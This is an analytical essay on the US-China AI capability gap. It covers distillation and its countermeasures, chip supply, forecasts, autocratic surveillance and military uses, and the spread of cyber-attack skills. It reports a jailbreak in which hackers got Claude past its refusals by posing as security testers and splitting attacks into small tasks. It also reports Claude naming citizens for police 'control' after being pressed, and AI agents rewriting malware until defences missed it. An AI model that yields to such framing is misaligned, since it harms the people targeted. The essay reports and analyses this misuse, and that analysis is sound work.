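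There is also a technical case that distillation matters much less. On this view, a teacher model's answers mainly help a new model get started. Once the new model can solve hard problems some of the time, it makes most of its progress through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's help by training a version of R1 with no worked examples, though the process was less efficient and the results were slightly odd. A developer without a teacher could also have its model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successes, or pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies pay theirs. The hard part is building enough varied problems with reliable checks, which distillation doesn't provide.

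Epoch AI agrees that followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning. This extra training may also explain how a distilled model can outperform the model whose outputs it was trained on. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, and gave GLM-5.1's cyber skills as an example.

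These arguments are convincing evidence that Chinese progress would continue without American models, but less convincing evidence that it would continue at nearly the same speed. The substitutes require compute or money, and Chinese developers are short of both. Half the gap is a reasonable central guess, but a quarter or three-quarters would not be surprising.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

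The guess may soon be tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about suspected distillation since April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. In August someone found a way to extract the reasoning that the companies' models produce before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have moved to block it. Both companies now hide the full reasoning and use automatic filters to catch attempts at bulk extraction. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation.

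Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data that distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. A 90% cut to the 180 million messages in its September report would still leave 18 million, more than it reported in February, while a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. The remaining messages should also be less useful without the reasoning.

Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

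Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude works on a customer's code, the customer can see every file it edits and every test it runs. A Chinese developer can record these steps, check that the code works, and train its own model on the recordings without seeing any of Claude's reasoning. About four-fifths of the exchanges in the February accusation came from MiniMax's campaign, which concentrated on this kind of work.

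Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the restrictions. If the restrictions reduced the benefit of distillation from the equivalent of having four times as many chips to twice as many, the lag in the illustration would grow from 6.5 months to almost ten. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that distillation at scale takes a lot of compute, so the new limits on renting American chips should also make it harder. The full effect may take months to appear, because Chinese developers can still train their next models on answers they collected before the autumn.

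## Can the lead last?

American companies will probably still have the best models in 2028, and the gap is more likely to widen than to narrow in 2027. After that, a lot depends on how many advanced AI chips China can make, which is very hard to forecast.

### Why the trend lines disagree

In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes. Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, or in early 2027 according to the post's closing notes, but would never overtake them on the ECI.

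Both forecasts assume that each country's models will keep improving along a curve of a particular shape. Artificial Analysis scores can't go above 100, so scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves, which flatten near the top. American models are closer to the top and their curve tends to flatten first, while the Chinese curve is still rising. The ECI has no ceiling, and the American trend on it rises at least as fast as the Chinese one, so the lines never cross.

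The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because when scaling01 converted the Artificial Analysis scores to a scale without one, the fastest progress by Moonshot and Z.ai was still faster than that of the American companies. The index's emphasis on agent tasks and short programming problems probably matters too, since developers can train models on these by trial and error. So the forecast that China will overtake is mainly about everyday programming and office work. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the old trend line is a poor guide to the current index.

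The ECI forecast is fragile for a different reason. If progress follows straight lines, the time to catch up is the gap in points divided by the difference between the two annual rates. Suppose the gap is five points. A follower that gains two points a year more than the leader catches up in two and a half years, but if the leader gains two points more, the gap doubles in the same time. These are scaling01's estimates of the rates:

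| Developer | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 25.0 |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

A single model changes Anthropic's estimated rate by seven points a year, so a two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Z.ai's line is also steeper than OpenAI's, so without Anthropic, the same method would project China taking the lead on the ECI as well.

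Trend lines also fail to predict sudden changes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. A line fitted to earlier scores would have badly underestimated later ones.

### Delayed releases

scaling01 also used the trends of individual companies to forecast when China would match Mythos Preview, and got 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. The trend for China as a whole gave March 2027. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published in December, the expectation was still that China would have such a model within months.

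The December dates now look optimistic. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, describes delays at both companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. It may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A person who knows the company's operations estimated Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027.

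American companies first publicly beat Kimi K3's ECI score in March 2026. If a delay like that meant no Chinese company had improved on K3's score by mid-2027, the gap would be about 16 months. This is an extreme case, because Moonshot has already released an updated K3, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are working on new models.

Chinese companies are also adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, according to the same report. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and claims that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model perform like one with two or three trillion.

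ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies at all, compared with six or seven now. That is a reasonable upper limit on what the campaign against distillation could achieve alone, because Chinese developers could still read papers, hire people and buy cheaper datasets. The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware suggests seems more likely for 2027. American companies could leave Chinese developers with even less to copy by reserving their best models for selected customers, but they would lose sales.

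### Bigger American data centres

Epoch AI expects the leading American companies soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. In April 2026 it guessed that the gap in computing power had not changed much, and that this was why the gap in capability had not either. If American companies now build faster than Chinese ones, both gaps should grow.

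The American lead may not grow by much. Interconnects noted in August that American companies had far more resources but still couldn't seem to pull away. This may be partly because each further doubling of the American advantage in compute adds only about three months to the lead, according to the Institute for Progress's figures.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that can write code and run experiments can help build its successor. The company with the best model gets the most help, so its lead could grow even if no company's chip supply changed. Epoch AI called this a wildcard. It thought the gains so far were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but would probably become game-changing within a few years.

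Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The company was assessing itself, but it is well placed to notice a doubling and had no obvious reason to hide one. A smaller speedup would still matter, because a company that worked 30% faster for a year would gain almost four months of progress.

Better programming has not led to equally faster progress, because experiments also need chips. If AI lets a researcher write experiments twice as fast but the company has no more chips to run them on, many of the experiments will have to wait.

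Chinese developers can use AI in their research too. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. Such code speeds up experiments, which is especially useful to a company that is short of chips.

If Chinese developers get every such improvement about seven months after the Americans, the lag will stay at seven months. But the difference between what American and Chinese models can do may still grow, because models will improve more in each month. Before the ECI accelerated in 2024, the best score was rising by about seven points a year, so a seven-month lag was worth about four points. At the current 14 points a year, the same lag is worth about eight.

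### Chinese chip production

China's best chance of closing the gap for good is to make enough chips of its own. In September Huawei brought forward its next AI chip by several months, as reported in The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives the plans of CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. The main dates are:

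| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | Huawei launches the Ascend 960DT, previously due in late 2027 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Huawei launches the Ascend 960PR |
| 2027 | CXMT's new Shanghai factory starts volume production |
| 2028 | Huawei launches the Ascend 970 |
| 2029 | Huawei launches the Ascend 980 |

Huawei says each generation of its chips will have about twice the computing power of the one before. Its current 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so if everything goes to plan, three doublings would bring the Ascend 980 to 16 quadrillion in 2029. That is about a third of the 50 quadrillion at which Nvidia's 2026 chip, the Rubin R200, is already rated for running models.

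Huawei hopes to compensate by linking up to 100,000 chips in one cluster. But Nvidia is shipping about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. To match Nvidia within three years, Huawei would have to multiply its output each year by nearly three times Nvidia's growth factor. If Nvidia's output doubled annually, Huawei's would have to grow almost sixfold annually. Faster chips would provide a factor of two, so Huawei would also have to make nearly three times as many chips each year as the year before.

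Huawei is already struggling to make enough chips. Xu Zhijun, one of its chairmen, admitted that Chinese demand far exceeds supply, according to the Taiwanese report *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* in United Daily News. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% because of component shortages. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models. That is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, but it is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s.

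Memory may remain the bottleneck. CXMT has three factories making ordinary memory, each able to produce about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned expansion could take the total past 600,000. But Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet mass-produce HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need. CXMT has reportedly started early trial production of HBM, although its stock market prospectus doesn't mention an HBM project. It made a $19.6 billion profit in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford to develop HBM but has little commercial reason to hurry.

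China will need even longer to produce its own chip-making machines. A start-up that Huawei supports has built a prototype of an advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, the older kind that SMIC now buys from ASML. Analysts cited by United Daily News think the prototype is several years away from meeting ASML's standard for mass production. Success would protect China against a ban on the older machines, but China would still lack extreme ultraviolet machines.

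Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. That share doesn't measure how many chips China will have, so it doesn't show that China will catch up. Huawei and other Chinese companies could reach 86% simply because the US and Chinese governments keep Nvidia out. The bank also expects China's market for AI computing power to reach as much as $96 billion in 2030. That is about an eighth of what the five largest American cloud and internet companies plan to invest in 2026, although their total includes much more than chips.

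### Looser controls

For the next year or two, decisions in Washington will probably matter more than anything Huawei does. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast a level of rented capacity for the end of 2027 that was more than three times Huawei's output this year.

The new rule could be weaker than it looks. The US government will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it can approve some rentals without changing the rule. The rule is also interim, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, and its legal basis could be challenged. The government has reversed decisions on chips before, including the H20 and the H200. Smugglers would also have more to gain if renting became impossible.

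### Stolen weights and slower progress

China could close the gap much faster by stealing a model's weights than by building chip factories. The weights are a file that can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A Chinese developer with the weights of the best American model could run it without having trained it. The developer could also remove its safeguards and use it to train other models, without the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on customers.

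If China stole a leading American model, it would still need chips to run the model and train its successor. A single theft would therefore close the gap immediately, but the gap would then start to grow again. Repeated thefts would be much more serious, because China could stay level without matching American investment. ChinaTalk includes theft among the ways China might draw on American progress, but the probability of theft is very hard to estimate.

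Additional compute might also come to yield less progress for every developer. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability already takes several times more compute than the last. Suppose doubling a developer's compute adds three points to its model's score. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so it is worth 12 points. If a doubling later adds only 1.5 points, the same advantage is worth six. Chinese models would then be closer to American ones in ability, but not necessarily fewer months behind, because American progress would also have slowed.

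A deliberate slowdown in the West would also shrink its lead, but ChinaTalk argues that the lead would probably not disappear, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was less certain about the longer run, which depends on future controls, smuggling and renting, and how much Beijing wants to spend. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian also doubts that China's talent, electricity or data will do much to narrow the gap soon.

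Some Chinese executives have been at least as pessimistic. Tang Jie of Z.ai, whom Epoch quotes, said the gap might be widening. He said this before Kimi K3 and his own company's GLM-5.2 came out, and by the summer it looked wrong. But GLM-5.5 has been delayed, so he may yet turn out to be right. Huawei's executives are more optimistic about their own field. Its chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, says CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on, matters less than it did two years ago.

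A Bloomberg Intelligence team led by Francis Chan forecast on 28 October 2026 that China will lead in language models by 2030. Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* summarises the report. Chan's team expects China to lead in eight of 17 industries, including large language models. But it expects American models to keep a slight edge in the most advanced AI, and China to fall short of self-sufficiency in chips. In this forecast, China's strength is applying AI at lower cost. The headline is therefore compatible with Epoch's view and is not evidence that Chinese models will be the most capable in 2030.

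### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasts that the United States would stay ahead have mostly been accurate. In 2023, Ding correctly predicted that the American lead would last, at least as measured by Epoch AI's index, although he overestimated its size. In 2025, Miller forecast that China's capacity to make the most advanced chips would be less than 5% of the West's. That also looks about right for 2026, if Huawei's output, about 4% of Nvidia's, is a fair guide.

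Predictions that China would take the lead have been less accurate. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* covers a prediction that a Chinese company would top a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five when the page was last updated, but none had taken and held first place. American models were clearly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. State of AI was more accurate in predicting that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on several, though by less than a percentage point on each of the three that State of AI lists.

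Extrapolating from the percentages in the news would have been a mistake. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A straight line through those numbers reaches zero around the end of the year, but by then Chinese companies were postponing their next models.

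Even very short-term forecasts can be wrong. In the days after Kimi K3's release, people tried to guess the ECI score that Epoch would give it. A commentator called Teortaxes guessed 157 to 158, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, and the blog's readers guessed 158 to 159. Epoch's score was 157.3, within Teortaxes's range. scaling01's provisional score, calculated from early benchmark results, was off by nearly two points, or about six weeks of progress at the frontier. The model already existed and most of these forecasters had seen its results on dozens of tests, so forecasts for 2030 deserve much wider margins.

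## What can autocratic states already do with AI?

Autocratic states can already use AI to watch their populations, track critics abroad and run large hacking campaigns, without having the best models. The evidence on weapons is less clear. Anthropic has caught people in China and Russia using Claude to write military software, but it has not shown that any of it reached the battlefield. Some of these states' security services also use American models they are not supposed to have, so the gap between Chinese and American developers does not reliably indicate what these states can do.

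### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some of the best evidence on AI and repression concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether Chinese police buy the technology in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and whether the companies that sell it benefit.

"AI-tocracy," a study of facial recognition in China, used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. It also searched almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

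Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), the number of AI contracts rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

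A local slump, for example, might cause both unrest and new spending on police. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm affects whether people also protest locally, but it has no obvious connection to police budgets. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

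It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. With everything in standard deviations, and police AI set to zero for an average place, their basic estimate is:

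effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

Weather that adds 0.92 to unrest in an average place adds 0.69, a quarter less, where police AI is one standard deviation above average. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

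This is decent but not conclusive evidence that police AI suppresses protest. The basic estimate is on the edge of statistical significance, and police chose where to put the technology. Censorship could also hide some unrest from the news, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The companies that supplied the police also gained. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, with some for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression can therefore help fund an AI industry, though the new products were mostly small improvements and the study covers only facial-recognition companies.

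Chinese police signed all these contracts before ChatGPT existed, so China's later lag in language models made no difference to them.

### Surveillance for export

A government can also buy surveillance technology from abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

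The imports also coincide with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. But the sales show that a state can use AI against its citizens without having its own AI industry.

### Language models in the security services

Language models can read what people write and do some of the work of analysts, translators and programmers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that used Claude in the first seven months of 2026, before the company banned their accounts.

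Anthropic linked one group of accounts to Chinese local police and state security. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A state security bureau turned its own methods into an AI manual for staff. It also asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student asked Claude for a report on people likely to cause trouble. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting named ten private citizens for "control", which can include coercive summonses and close monitoring.

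Most of the benefit came from saving labour. An intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once employed many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, a single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In another case, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur army units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security.

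Iran and Mali show what states without a leading AI developer can do. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to program a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It covers all three of the country's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It can intercept calls and texts, recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the dossier tool does not require a warrant. The system and its AI models run on local computers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

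Most of this work is translating, sorting, summarising and ordinary programming, which a model several months behind the frontier should be able to do. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it can't say how often the same agencies use other models, including Chinese ones. The agencies may use those models much more often, since nobody would ban them for it.

However, these cases are a weak argument for engaging China on safety. Surveillance systems that find dissidents are doing what their owners want, and Beijing is unlikely to give them up in talks about AI accidents. The cases better support stronger safeguards at American companies, although those would have little effect on open-weight models that a government runs itself.

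### Military software in China and Russia

Anthropic also found people using Claude for weapons work. The projects had reached very different stages:

| Project | User | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Control system for anti-torpedo weapons | Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| Planning attacks on radar and air defences | A Chinese researcher linked to military research institutions | Twelve versions of a working software suite |
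| Attack drone swarm | Freelancers in Russia | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Guided rocket | A group in northern Yemen | A test launch that apparently failed |

The anti-torpedo proposal was meant for the Chinese navy, but it is evidence only of what the supplier hoped to sell. The planning software was further along. It calculated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. The 2024 statement on human control by the American and Chinese leaders covers nuclear weapons but doesn't cover software like this.

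Anthropic does not report that the Chinese armed forces adopted either system. They may have similar or better software built without Claude, which Anthropic could not see. The planning suite's developer had connected it to an AI model on an internal network, so the project could probably continue after the ban.

Russia has no leading AI developer, but its drone project did not need one. A drone can carry only a small computer, so the best data-centre models would be of little direct use to it. The freelancers planned to put a small language model on each drone to choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. Other software would use the drone's camera to steer it to a target. The system could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval.

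The developers used footage of fighting in Ukraine to train a system to recognise targets, and they used a point in the Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not think they were a state organisation. Their work is therefore evidence of what a few skilled people in Russia can build, not of what the Russian army has in service.

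### The GTG-1002 campaign

The clearest case of a state apparently using a rival country's frontier model came in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

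The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An attack went roughly as follows:

1. A person chose a target, and Claude mapped its networks and looked for weaknesses.
2. Claude wrote code to exploit a weakness and tested whether it would work.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems.
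5. Claude searched the stolen data for anything valuable, and a person approved what to take.

In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work over the whole campaign.

Claude is trained to refuse this kind of request. The hackers got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Most of their other tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the new part was the system that let Claude use them together.

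The American lead in AI did not protect these victims, because the attackers, GTG-1002, used an American model and did not have to wait for Chinese developers to catch up. Access to a good model can matter more to an intelligence agency than where the model was made.

Russian spies also seem to be using AI. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, whose methods match those of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. AI agents checked whether security products detected the hackers' malware and rewrote it until they didn't. The hackers also copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

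Relying on a foreign company's models has a disadvantage, because the company can revoke access. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them over ten days. But bans often don't last. In 2026 the company shut down a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and its operator returned within days. Others used stolen access keys, which made their activity look like a legitimate customer's.

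### Doubts about Anthropic's account

China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. One would expect this denial whether or not the accusation was true. But outsiders can check little in Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, because it does not explain why the company blames the Chinese state, name any victims, or list technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.

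The 80–90% figure is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the skill it supplied. People still built the system, picked the targets and made the important decisions. Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention", which is generous because people had to approve each break-in. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it is good at catching misuse.

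The 2026 report makes the earlier one more believable because it describes several other groups working in similar ways and gives technical details for many of them. But it comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is reasonable to accept that the campaign happened and that Claude did much of the routine work, but the exact share and who gave the orders are less certain.

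### Where "good enough" is not enough

These uses can succeed despite mistakes. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down, but a failed login did little harm. A drone that mistakes its own side's soldiers for the enemy could do much more. Better models may reduce such errors, so a state with weaker models could have to accept more accidents or keep more people involved.

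Computing power also limits how many people a state can monitor with language models. One Chinese contractor's system processed about 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day for government briefings, which takes very little computing power. Reading just 1,000 tokens a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people would mean processing 1.4 trillion tokens a day. This would take scarce chips that Chinese companies need to train models and serve customers. Police can save computing power by using simpler software to pick out a few people and using language models only on them, but they would miss more of what they are looking for.

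AI also can't replace missing hardware or expertise. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for ways to get European-made products, including German magnetic sensors, through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Claude could write the emails, but the manager still needed someone to sell the sensors. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude as software engineers, but Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

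The claim that autocratic states already have enough technology is weakest for the newest frontier abilities. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

Being limited to older models can reduce how much help a researcher gets from AI. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not name spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is consistent with its statement that these models can't do expert-level biology research.

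## How soon do dangerous capabilities spread?

In August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced a model that nearly matched it on a demanding test of hacking skill. Z.ai has since published the model's weights. There is much less public evidence about biological and chemical weapons, where a few months' warning would probably help defenders less.

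### The threshold argument

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can break into an ordinary company's network by itself. A follower that stays seven months behind the leader would reach that point seven months later, however fast capabilities are growing. Faster growth would widen the gap between what the two can do at any given time. UK AISI measures cyber skill by the length of the tasks, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The leader could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower could at the slower rate, and 2.8 times as long at the faster one.

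The argument has some weak points. A lag in general ability may not apply to a particular skill, and a follower might decide not to build or release a dangerous model. The threshold for what counts as dangerous can also move, since a follower that catches up after defenders have fixed their software will have less to attack, though the threshold for biological weapons is closer to fixed.

### The lag in cyber skills

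UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks require only a technical background, while the eight hardest usually take someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model also had ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

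On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. The network attack was harder for both. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

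UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The new tests probably underestimate the Chinese models slightly, because the researchers didn't tune their setup to get the models' best performance. But the simulated network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about fields other than cyber security.

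Price matters too, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one attempt with the American model.

### Has a Chinese developer matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks. The version that Anthropic gave its partners completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the other, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

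A lag of four to seven months would put a Chinese equivalent between early August and early November 2026. UK AISI declined to predict this because it couldn't tell whether open models would repeat such a large jump. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, had said in June that open models could soon have similar cyber skills. scaling01's forecasts were for general ability and ranged from December 2026 to March 2027.

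Early claims that a Chinese model had matched Mythos were wrong. In June, NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos* reported that security researchers thought GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding software flaws. CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of the software and the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

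Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its own ExploitBench score, which CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported. It is much closer to Mythos Preview's:

| Model | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
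| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4 | Z.ai |

Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 24% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. But Anthropic's own comparison also found that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were close. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic's report on the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

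Z.ai wants customers to think its model is good, and Anthropic wants governments to worry about unrestricted Chinese models, so both had reasons to exaggerate. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which had less at stake, found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This fits the scores in the table.

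The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 longer, multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular also found that code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so memory could also have raised the scores of both American and Chinese models there.

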